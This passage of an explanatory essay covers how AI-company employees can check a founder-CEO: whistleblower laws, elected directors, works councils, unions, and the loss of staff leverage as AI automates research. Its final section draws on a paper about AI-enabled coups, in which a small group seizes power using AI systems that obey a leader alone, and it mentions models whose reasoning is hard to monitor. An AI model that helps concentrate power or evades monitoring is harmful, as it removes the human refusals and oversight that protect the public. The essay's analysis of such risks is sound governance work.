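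But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a dangerous flaw, may not qualify. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Somebody who warns that a model could help criminals steal $300 million would therefore need to show that the company had broken the law to be protected.

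Even employees who are covered may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and let them report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. This would close a gap that the signers of the 2024 letter criticized. Grassley tried to rush the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For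 Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to that bill at the end of November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may change the proposals' chances of passing.

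Congress could also weaken the protection from retaliation that California's SB 53 gives employees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal rules. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would cancel most of the leading state AI laws. Whether employees kept SB 53's protection would depend on the final wording of any such bill.

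### Elected directors, works councils and unions

The Brookings essay proposes that researchers use their bargaining power to win a permanent say in how their company is run. They could elect a board member or form a works council, a body of elected employees that management must consult. The essay suggests that a board's discussion about firing a chief executive might go differently if the board included a staff representative.

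Letting employees elect a director might help, but perhaps not in the way people worried about founders' power would like. In November 2023, a director elected by OpenAI's staff would almost certainly have wanted Altman back. That director could have usefully warned the rest of the board how staff would react, but would also have been one more vote for Altman. An employee-elected director would probably own shares too, and would have to keep many of the board's discussions secret from the staff who elected them.

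Some employees worry that sharing power would slow their company down. The essay argues that consulting workers can make a company more competitive, and there is some evidence for this from Germany. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies that had to give workers a third of their board seats with similar companies that a change in the law had exempted. The companies with worker directors invested more, and their wages were not noticeably higher. But few of the companies studied resembled an AI company, where a delay of a few weeks can let a rival get ahead.

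A works council might restrain a popular leader better than a board seat would. It could combine concerns from different teams into one request and present it without naming who raised them. If it could also write privately to the board's safety committee, the leader couldn't easily keep those concerns from directors. But a council with only a right to be consulted can't block a release. American labour law also stops employers from setting up or dominating a body that negotiates with them over working conditions, so staff would need to create the council themselves or limit it to model safety.

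Anthropic's staff may need such a body less, because their Class E shares already give them votes on certain matters. At OpenAI, staff could elect a director only if the OpenAI Foundation promised to appoint the person they chose.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees form a union, or something like one. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without an official union. For example, a company can't fire them for striking over whistleblower protections or the size of a safety team. If they strike over a danger to the public that has nothing to do with their jobs, they lose this protection and have to rely on being hard to replace. Many senior researchers manage other people, and the law generally doesn't protect supervisors.

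Unions at different companies could also coordinate. Suppose Altman told his researchers to build a model whose reasoning was hard to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. OpenAI's researchers could refuse on condition that Anthropic's did too. Astral Codex Ten admits such coordination might be on the edge of what the law allows, and companies without such unions could still build such models.

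Employees at rival companies can act together. In 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting limits on military uses of AI. They argued that the government was using each company's fear that the others would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were resisting the government more than their own chief executives, but joint letters could also work against a chief executive who says that competition leaves the company no choice.

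### When AI does more of the research

Employees' power to check a founder-CEO depends on the company needing its researchers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power, and part of its argument also applies to companies. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse to do what they think is wrong, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd or officials refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation, especially if the systems obey the leader alone.

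The chief executive of an AI company with enough AI systems capable of doing research could survive a staff walkout that would have ruined the company in 2023. The chief executive would also hear fewer objections, because fewer people would be in a position to notice a problem and refuse to continue.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that is right, the work is changing very quickly. But Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and humans supervised Claude's work. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could do the same work with 26% fewer researchers.

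Researchers could even gain leverage for a while as AI automates their work. Suppose that building a model requires 100 tasks and AI can do 90 of them. The people who can do the other 10 can still stop the project by leaving, and each of them is worth more because the AI systems can't finish the model without them. Their leverage would disappear only when AI could do the last few tasks, and might then disappear very suddenly.

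However, fewer people would hold the power during that period. A leader might need the agreement of 20 experts instead of 500 researchers, and it is much easier to befriend 20 people or pay them whatever they ask. The other 480 would already have lost their leverage. Twenty people could also organise more easily against a leader, so much would depend on who they were and how they had been chosen.

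Astral Codex Ten says AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027 and urges them to organise before then. The date is speculative, but the advice applies whenever researchers may become easier to replace. They should use their bargaining power now to get protections that would outlast it, such as outside audits and a rule that no one person can secretly change whom the company's AI systems obey. A staff vote would be less reliable, because a company that needs only a few employees can choose them for their loyalty.
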